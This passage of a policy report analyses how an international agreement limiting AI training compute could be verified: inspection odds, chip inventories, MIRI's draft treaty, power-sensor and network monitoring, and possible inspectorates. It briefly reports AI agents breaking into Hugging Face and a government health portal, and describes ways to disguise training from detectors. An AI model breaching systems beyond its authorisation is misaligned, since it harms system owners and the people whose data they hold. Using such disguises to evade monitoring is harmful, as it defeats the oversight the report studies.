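Arithmetic cannot decide how much verification is enough, but it can show what a given number of inspections would achieve. Suppose a state declares 200 sites, 4 of them are in breach, and inspectors visit 40 chosen at random. They leave 160 sites unvisited. The first violating site has a 160 in 200 chance of being one of these. If it is, the second has a 159 in 199 chance, and so on. The chance that all four escape is

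(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41

The inspectors therefore have about a 59 percent chance of visiting at least one violator. But they may visit a violator and still miss the breach. The table compares inspectors who always recognise a breach with inspectors who miss half the breaches in the buildings they visit.

| Sites inspected | Chance of a finding, perfect inspectors | Chance of a finding, inspectors who miss half |
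|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 19% |
| 40 | 59% | 34% |
| 80 | 87% | 59% |
| 100 | 94% | 68% |
| 200 | 100% | 94% |

Missing half the breaches at inspected sites lowers the chance of detection about as much as halving the number of visits. Better training or instruments can therefore help as much as a much larger staff, and the host may find them easier to accept. Additional visits also help less as their number grows. With perfect inspectors, going from 20 sites to 40 adds 24 percentage points to the chance of detection, but going from 80 to 100 adds only 7.

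Random inspection is much more likely to detect widespread cheating than to find a violation at a single site. If only one site is in breach, 40 perfect inspections have a 20 percent chance of finding it, and reaching 95 percent would take 190.

The same calculation shows how much the earthquake estimates mattered in 1963. Suppose 100 tremors a year remained unexplained and 5 of them were secret tests. Seven random inspections would have had a 31 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and three would have had a 14 percent chance. With only 25 unexplained tremors, 5 of them still tests, three inspections would have had a 50 percent chance. These tremor counts are invented, but they suggest that the number of unexplained tremors could matter more than whether there were three inspections or seven. The calculation also assumes that inspectors who reached a test site would find proof.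 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in 1959 that the chance of a successful inspection was "very small".

Inspectors rarely have to choose at random. If intelligence narrowed the 200 sites to 20 that included all 4 violators, ten visits would have a 96 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, slightly higher than the chance with 100 random visits. The statistician John Tukey was developing ways to choose test ban inspections more effectively in 1959, and American officials thought intelligence could help. But a government may not want to share its intelligence, as with challenge inspections. If most inspections follow tips, a state that is good at keeping secrets will receive few visits, so an inspectorate probably needs some random visits as well.

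None of these percentages applies if the breach is at an undeclared site. Inspectors could visit all 200 declared sites with perfect instruments and would still miss it. The calculation can't include undeclared sites because nobody knows how many there are. The Identification Commission had the same problem with people who never received an application form, since it could check only the applications that reached it. Errors in an inventory of AI chips would have a similar effect.

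Finding an undeclared site takes other kinds of evidence, such as satellite images, testimony from defectors, or records showing that a factory bought more material than its declared sites used. It also takes a right to inspect undeclared places. An agreement that promises "95 percent confidence" should therefore specify whether the figure covers the whole country or only the declared sites.

### Rules to settle before the first finding

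The parties should start by agreeing on a detection goal, meaning the size of breach they want to catch and the chance of catching it. In the example, inspectors need 87 inspections to have a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of four violators. A detection goal would not have ended the argument between Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it would have given them something to discuss besides whether to allow three or seven inspections.

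The goal also needs a time limit. If inspectors draw a new random sample of 40 sites every year and the same four remain in breach, the chance of having visited at least one rises from 59 percent to 83 percent after two years and 93 percent after three. Those odds are good enough if the breach takes a decade to become dangerous, but not if it takes six months. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect the diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material has not been in a reactor, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

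The false alarm rate also needs a limit. Suppose inspectors wrongly report a breach at 2 percent of innocent sites. Over 40 visits to an innocent state, they would have a 55 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. In the original example, even inspectors who never missed a breach would on average raise about as many false alarms as true ones. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence. If a second independent check with the same error rate had to confirm every report, the chance of falsely accusing the innocent state would fall to about 1.6 percent. A second check that used the same faulty instrument would add little.

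Some results will stay ambiguous after every check, so the agreement has to say who decides them and by when. Letting the inspectorate decide is quick, but governments may refuse to give it that power. Leaving the decision to member states lets their alliances influence it. An agreement can also allow a finding of "unresolved", as long as the finding has a deadline and leads to a further step, such as wider access within 30 days. Otherwise a state that is hiding something could be content to let its case stay unresolved for years.

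A plebiscite could handle voters whose eligibility is disputed by sealing their ballots separately and ruling on their eligibility only if those ballots might change the result. This would work for a few thousand disputed votes, but in Western Sahara there were more appeals than accepted voters.

Finally, the parties have to agree on what a finding leads to. The American draft of the 1963 test ban treaty tied the right to leave the treaty to nuclear explosions. The Soviet side refused to mention explosions, and the negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" that endangered a country's supreme interests. Each state could judge for itself whether such an event had happened, without having to prove it. But the only response the clause offered was to leave the treaty, which is too drastic for a small or doubtful breach. An agreement with smaller responses, such as extra inspections or a pause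 in the injured side's own withdrawals, would let governments act to stop a breach without ending the deal.

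## Declaring and restricting AI chips

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so an agreement on AI compute would start with the same problem that stalled the voter roll in Western Sahara. A state could declare most of its chips, admit inspectors to every declared site, and train a forbidden model on the rest.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. To prevent this, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs and tracks the chips that could perform them. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will to sign the treaty today and that many of their numbers are guesses. But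 the draft attaches a figure or a date to most obligations, so it is easier to test than a general proposal.

### What a state could give up

The mildest concession for states is to declare where their chips are. Under the draft, they would have 120 days from its entry into force to register every cluster above a certain size and gather the chips in declared facilities. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers. Large data centres would stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

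A state could also slow the connections between its chips. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of, for example, 128 chips could keep fast internal links but have only slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions but would struggle to train a large model together. The restriction would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

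A state could also stop training runs, switch chips off or destroy them. The draft requires states to power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

| Concession | How a state could reverse it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Resume from the last saved copy | Hours |
| Switching chips off | Restore the power | Hours to days |
| Slowing the links between chips | Reconnect the fast cables | Days to weeks |
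| Moving chips to declared sites | Expel the inspectors, or move the chips again | Days to months |
| Destroying chips | Buy or make new ones | Months to years |
| Destroying chips and the factories that make them | Rebuild the supply chain | A decade or more |

These times are rough estimates, except for the last, which comes from Scher and colleagues. Steps that are easy to reverse, such as Iran's storage of its centrifuges, shorten breakout time, which is how long a state needs to build the forbidden system once it decides to break the agreement. If inspectors take a month to notice that a rival has restarted its chips, the rival gets a month's lead. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because the chips have valuable permitted uses, and they are optimistic that strong monitoring would leave time to respond.

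Revealing a secret site cannot be undone, as would also have been true under the Baruch Plan. No one can recall a model once its developer has published the parameters either, so the draft lets people keep using such models and limits only how much they may train them further.

The mediators in Kashmir never settled whether a militia counted as troops, and a compute agreement would have similar trouble with hardware that can train AI but was built for something else. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex and relies mainly on total capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Chips form a cluster if they total more than 16 H100-equivalents and they share a site, have fast connections or work together over a network. One rack of newer Nvidia hardware, the GB200 NVL72, exceeds that threshold.

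### Telling permitted uses from forbidden ones

How well anyone could check these concessions depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) propose two tests for technologies with both military and civilian uses. The first is whether an outsider can tell the uses apart, and the second is how deeply the technology is built into civilian life and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to find a breach. If the technology is deeply built in, closer access exposes more unrelated secrets, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. States have the most trouble controlling a technology when both are true.

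Limits on the use of AI chips are hard to verify for two reasons. First, a cluster looks much the same to a visitor whether it is answering questions or training a new model, and even an inspector who knows that it is training has to work out whether the run is within the limit. Second, the same data centres may also serve banks, hospitals and armies.

A sensor that recognised training without reading any data would help with the first test. The draft agreement asks states to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which is meant to help with the second. It also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which would make it easier for governments to accept. But the weakest checks might then be in military data centres, where a government could most easily hide a training run.

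### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Limit | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| Post-training threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Monitored threshold | 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring of larger runs |
| Cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Requires larger clusters to be in declared, monitored facilities |

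Developers have already trained models with more computation than the strict threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they expect the same amount of computation to produce better models each year.

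The cluster limit is meant to let owners of small undeclared clusters do small training runs while making forbidden ones impractically slow. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which specify a threshold. Their bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. With a lower limit, inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips.

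### How many chips an inventory can miss

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If the inventory covers 5 million chips and misses 1 percent of them, the missing 50,000 could finish the run in about 58 days.

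These assumptions are now too cautious. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a 1 percent error would be 202,000 chips. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Scher and colleagues' timings for 16 H100s imply about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. The table uses that speed, though newer chips are faster.

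| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Time that 202,000 missing chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 129,000 | 57 days |

The times in the last column are minimums, because they assume that one state holds all the missing chips and can make them work together. A short run also could not use 200,000 chips efficiently. If clerks in thousands of buildings each miscounted a few chips, the total error could be large but harmless. An inventory that was accurate except for one missing building would be much more dangerous. An agreement should therefore define its accuracy goal by the largest cluster the count could miss, rather than as a percentage.

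To rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could miss no more than about 6 chips in every 10,000. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be about 6 in every million.

Public knowledge of who owns AI chips and where they are is far from complete, though intelligence agencies presumably know more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million chips, or about 5 percent, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and the large facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15 percent of the chips.

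Under the draft's timetable, a state could also finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before its first register was due on day 120, because 32,000 chips need only 90 days at the slower speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would bring the most dangerous sites under monitoring sooner, but they warn that it might also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

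### Finding the chips

The main surveys of AI verification mostly recommend the same tools. Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Mauricio Baker and colleagues (in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*) all propose inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on and off the chips, and challenge inspections. Some of these tools are much closer to being ready than others.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
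|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips a state admits to having | Possible now | Leaves out undeclared chips |
| Supply-chain records | Where new chips went | Possible now | Forged papers and resale |
| Site visits | Whether declared chips are present and working | Possible now | Cost, and dummy equipment |
| Cameras and video | Whether chips have left a site | Possible now | Staged or synthetic video |
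| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Works above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Location attestation | Roughly where a working chip is | About a year away for export checks | Stolen keys, and chips not yet in use |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Tests on single chips | Bad baseline recordings, and false alarms |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Designed but not built | Hidden connections |
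| Recomputation | Whether the declared work is what ran | Parts tested separately | Needs computers that both sides trust |

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip as it left. However, China is developing its own supply chain, and factory records would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

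Those chips often pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor and a reseller. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on shipping documents as low in effectiveness because sellers can forge papers or hide behind shell companies. In a site visit, an inspector checks the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the register. The paper rates these visits as high in effectiveness, though they are costly and intrusive.

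Even an on-site inspection can fail to reveal that chips are missing. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check who their guides are and test whether the machines work.

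Video tours are cheaper, but the host can stage them or fake them with AI. An auditor could instead ask a customer, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald think this would be highly effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. Fixed cameras inside a declared site could show whether chips leave. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, so this would need little new technology.

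Location attestation estimates where a chip is from the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because signals in optical fibre travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second. Several servers can narrow the area. The method works poorly for chips that have not yet been installed. Scher and Thiergart also point out that anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else.

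Avellar and Grunewald consider a check useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for stopping smugglers, who want to make a profit, but a treaty needs a higher one because a government might spend billions and use its intelligence services to hide a single cluster.

Undeclared data centres are a harder problem, especially small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look odd beside a fairly small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records, since millions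 of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

MIRI's cluster limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate, and would rely on sales records, police powers and informants to find them. These methods might work in a state that wants to enforce the limit on its own companies, but they are much less reassuring when the state itself is hiding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they base the 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection on a single study and think intelligence agencies may do better.

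Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A project that large needs many staff, some of whom might report a violation or reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and interviews could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work with a loyal or frightened workforce.

### Checking what the chips do

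Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to account for the time each one spends working. Suppose a declared centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 97 percent of their working time over 90 days. The remaining 270,000 chip-days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, amount to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run but nine times MIRI's strict threshold. The same monitoring could therefore be adequate for a treaty that sets its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP but not for one that uses MIRI's threshold.

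In 2026, researchers tested several ways to account for how chips were used. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature. Its method identified training about 98 percent of the time overall, but only 43 percent against the most effective disguise. An operator could also falsify the readings, since it controls the software that reports them.

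Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. When the chip updates a model's parameters during training, it leaves a recognisable pattern in the current. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their software had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, until an extra rule raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

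*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what declared work looks like and flags anything else, because a violator might invent a disguise that nobody had tested. In a test on a single H200 with a small model, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

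Like an arms inspection, this method depends on an honest baseline. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the declared work, the detector may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors can test the detector by running known training themselves, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption. They would do better to control the chips while recording.

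False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. If each chip in a centre of 100,000 had its own detector with the same error rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could investigate only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. Nobody has shown that this works, because the tests with power-cable sensors used one chip at a time.

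Another approach is to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that would do this, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that could form one. The device computes a hash of all data entering or leaving, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, but they can later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it.

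Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building through the monitored cables. It would not stop the training, and someone would still have to make sure the building had no hidden cable or radio link.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. For this, the operator has to save copies of the model during training, so that inspectors can start from one copy and check whether they reach the next. Retraining the model from the beginning would not work because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs with different random starting points produce different models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how to choose which parts of the training to replay when a company trains an existing model further for a customer. But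 its auditor sees the state of the model, which a government would be unlikely to show a rival.

The same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, because chips round and add in different ways. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplication results of three generations of Nvidia chips. Matrix multiplication is the main calculation in AI training. An inspector using this method would not need the same chips as the operator, but the two sides would still need computers that both trusted not to leak the model.

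Security features built into AI chips could eventually show the most about what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues expect versions that could resist a capable state to take another two to five years. A separate secure processor attached to existing chips might take under two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart. Until such devices are ready, inspectors would have to be on site constantly, or the chips would have to stay off.

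### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Under the draft, anyone could then train it without approval, and training would take about a week on 16 H100s.

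Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body that reviewed the threshold every year might learn of such a jump too late.

The parties could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, too few for satellites to find reliably. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a secret project. But inspectors would find new algorithms much harder to count than chips, which have serial numbers.

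Developers also use computation after the initial training, some of it for post-training, which is further training to improve a model's reasoning or teach it new tasks. The draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. The parties would also have to decide whether several smaller runs on the same model count as one.

Heavier inference is harder to limit. Since OpenAI released its o-series models in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models work longer on each question. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so none of the draft's training thresholds apply. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that inference with existing models did not obviously help much in building superhuman AI, but models have improved since then. If inference became dangerous, they say, controlling it would take more invasive measures. Slow connections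 and power sensors would help little, because they are meant to let inference continue while preventing or detecting training.

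## Who could verify a compute agreement, and in what order

Someone has to install cameras, sensors and chip registers, read them, and decide what an odd reading means. In early December 2026, nobody had that job for AI. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they had announced no limit on training and no way to verify one.

### The talks of 2026

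American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After the visit, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to a fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). SI, or "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's foreign ministry described both steps in similar terms but used the word "AI", according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times).

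Neither government has publicly defined an incident, but there are some obvious candidates. In July nearly 700 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing the reports. Each would probably need technical staff for this, and the same people could later help test monitoring equipment.

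On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US,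 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), so the phrase could mean anything from a shared testing standard to a limit on training.

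None of this commits either government to slowing AI development, since a government can support human control and still want its companies to build more capable models as fast as they can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

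### Four candidates

If the politics changed, American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missiles. Mutual inspection needs no global body, so it would avoid one American objection. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both countries could also send experts, since each has plenty of people who have trained large models.

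Engineers from a rival government would gain the most from seeing inside a data centre. A Soviet officer who watched crates leave a missile plant in Utah learned little that he could use at home, but an engineer who saw how an American laboratory connects its chips might copy the arrangement within months. Either government could also end the inspections by refusing entry to inspectors, as Russia did under New START. Many of the chips that matter are in other countries, where neither side has any right to inspect.

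In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, suggests a secretariat that the two governments in an agreement run together. In his example, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a threshold and let the secretariat monitor it. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The secretariat receives only the records that the agreement specifies. It compares them with chip inventories and, if they suggest a breach, asks for managed access, a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets.

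A body that two governments control equally could deadlock like the Korean commission, which sent no inspectors when its members split evenly. Daley does not propose a voting rule. One solution would be to let a visit go ahead unless both governments vote to stop it, so that the accused government could not block it alone. A government that dislikes this rule might accept it if visits were subject to an annual quota. The Soviet Union once offered to give up its veto in return for such a quota.

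A new international inspectorate could cover every country with large data centres, and other governments would give its findings more weight. But the White House has rejected anything like it, and such bodies take years to build.

Middle powers could take a smaller role. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that countries such as Australia cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can convene talks and draft rules that neither rival would want to propose to the other. He means rules that a state would want to follow whatever its rival did, such as keeping a human in charge of lethal force. A limit on training is different, because a state that observes it alone falls behind. Australia is also an American ally, so China might reject it for the same reason the UN Command rejected the Soviet Union as a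 neutral in Korea. A country that both sides accept could still provide a building for joint tests and a locked store for equipment, without seeing anyone's secrets.

| Candidate | Acceptability | Expertise | Secrecy | Freedom from veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese inspectors | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but each side must admit its main rival | High | Poor | Each side draws its own conclusions, but either can close its sites |
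| Joint secretariat | Probably the easiest for these two governments | High, if both send good people | Better, if it receives only narrow records | Depends on what happens in a tie |
| New international inspectorate | The United States opposes global governance of AI | Hard to recruit | The rival need not see the data, but staff from many countries could leak them | Good, if inspections start automatically |
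| Middle power as host or convener | Depends on the country | Limited | Good, since the host need not see any data | The host has no inspection powers to block |

A joint secretariat in a third country seems the most realistic first step, perhaps with a few staff from other countries whom both governments have approved. An international inspectorate would become more useful as other states joined, which fits the pattern in past treaties.

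### The Alva Myrdal Centre proposal

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate from the beginning, rather than giving the job to the IAEA. They would model its institutions on the OPCW, especially the way it involves industry. Its technical design would borrow from the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, which has 337 facilities worldwide.

The proposal has three layers. First, a global network would monitor electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud use, and readings that companies volunteer. Second, inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and would also visit sites when the network detected something odd or a member state asked. Third, some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, so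 the system should not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another.

Like the fixed criteria in the Western test ban plan, automatic triggers spare a government from having to make an accusation. But the suspected state would control much of the data that sets them off, and it could stop volunteering readings or tell its power companies to send less detail. The rules would therefore have to treat missing data as an anomaly too.

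The parties would also have to decide how unusual a reading must be to trigger an inspection. Suppose the network watches 1,000 data centres, and each has a 1 percent chance every month of producing an anomaly for an innocent reason. The inspectorate would have to make 120 visits a year even if nobody cheated. Requiring two unrelated anomalies in the same month, each with that 1 percent chance, would reduce this to about one visit a year, but a violator could then escape inspection by hiding either signal.

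Staffing may be a harder problem than triggers. By the same proposal's figures, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced models may earn $500,000 to $3 million, at least about four times as much. Governments could afford to close the gap. Two hundred engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about the price of 6,400 H100 chips in 2025. Not every inspector would need to be such an engineer, since checking serial numbers takes no knowledge of machine learning.

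The engineers' career plans could be a bigger problem than their pay. Most would come from a handful of companies and might expect to return to them, bringing knowledge of what they had seen at competitors. Barring them from returning for two or three years would reduce that risk but make recruitment even harder. Copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on service would add to the turnover.

Inspection methods would also change quickly. Most chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to need new procedures every 6 to 24 months. If every revision needed the consent of all members, one member could make the inspections obsolete by refusing to update them. The inspectorate would therefore need authority to change technical methods by itself, within limits the treaty sets.

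### When better monitoring reveals more

Daley thinks that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that can spot a forbidden training run can also reveal other information from the same data. A rival might use a long series of reports that each run stayed within the limit to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's data centres are. The inspected state must also consider what better software could extract years later from data that its rival had kept.

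A government with these worries will hand over less. The other side is then less sure that this government is complying, and opponents of the agreement on that other side can use the doubt to demand closer inspection. Those demands make the first government more worried about spying, so it hands over even less.

Coe and Vaynman's minimum and maximum levels of openness help show how a technical improvement could destroy a deal. Suppose a state must share 50 pieces of information about a data centre to reassure its rival and can safely share up to 60, so a deal is possible. Better software then cuts the number the rival needs to 35, but it also lets the rival infer much more from each piece. The state can now safely share only 30, which is too few for a deal.

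These figures are invented, and a deal would still have been possible if the safe maximum had fallen only to 40. Daley's argument shows that the loop can happen, but not how often it does. Satellites had the opposite effect when they made the SALT I agreements possible. A state also can't avoid all exposure by refusing inspections, because a rival can study its power use, hiring and publications without a treaty.

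Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Designers of a monitoring system should specify what it could reveal besides compliance, and test how much leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. They should also limit how long anyone keeps the data, and let the inspected state audit what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether the same methods would work against a determined state.

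He would also have experts try to defeat the system before politicians argue about it. The testers would agree in advance on which evasions to try, disclose their funding, let other teams repeat the work and publish their margins of error. A panel that both sides trust would handle the methods too sensitive to publish. Opponents of the nuclear test ban could stress the risk that muffled explosions would go undetected because nobody had settled how practical muffling was. An agreed test result would make such an objection harder to revive whenever a deal came close, but only among people who trusted the panel.

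Daley's answer also depends on timing. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, it is too late to warn the injured side. He therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that the parties agree on beforehand, such as extra inspections or suspended access to each other's markets.

### Equipment that both sides can examine

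The two governments might need to trust people less if they could take the verification equipment apart. Engineers are already building some of it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot system for rerunning a sample of the work done on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Both companies are describing their own work, and both would benefit if governments used such equipment.

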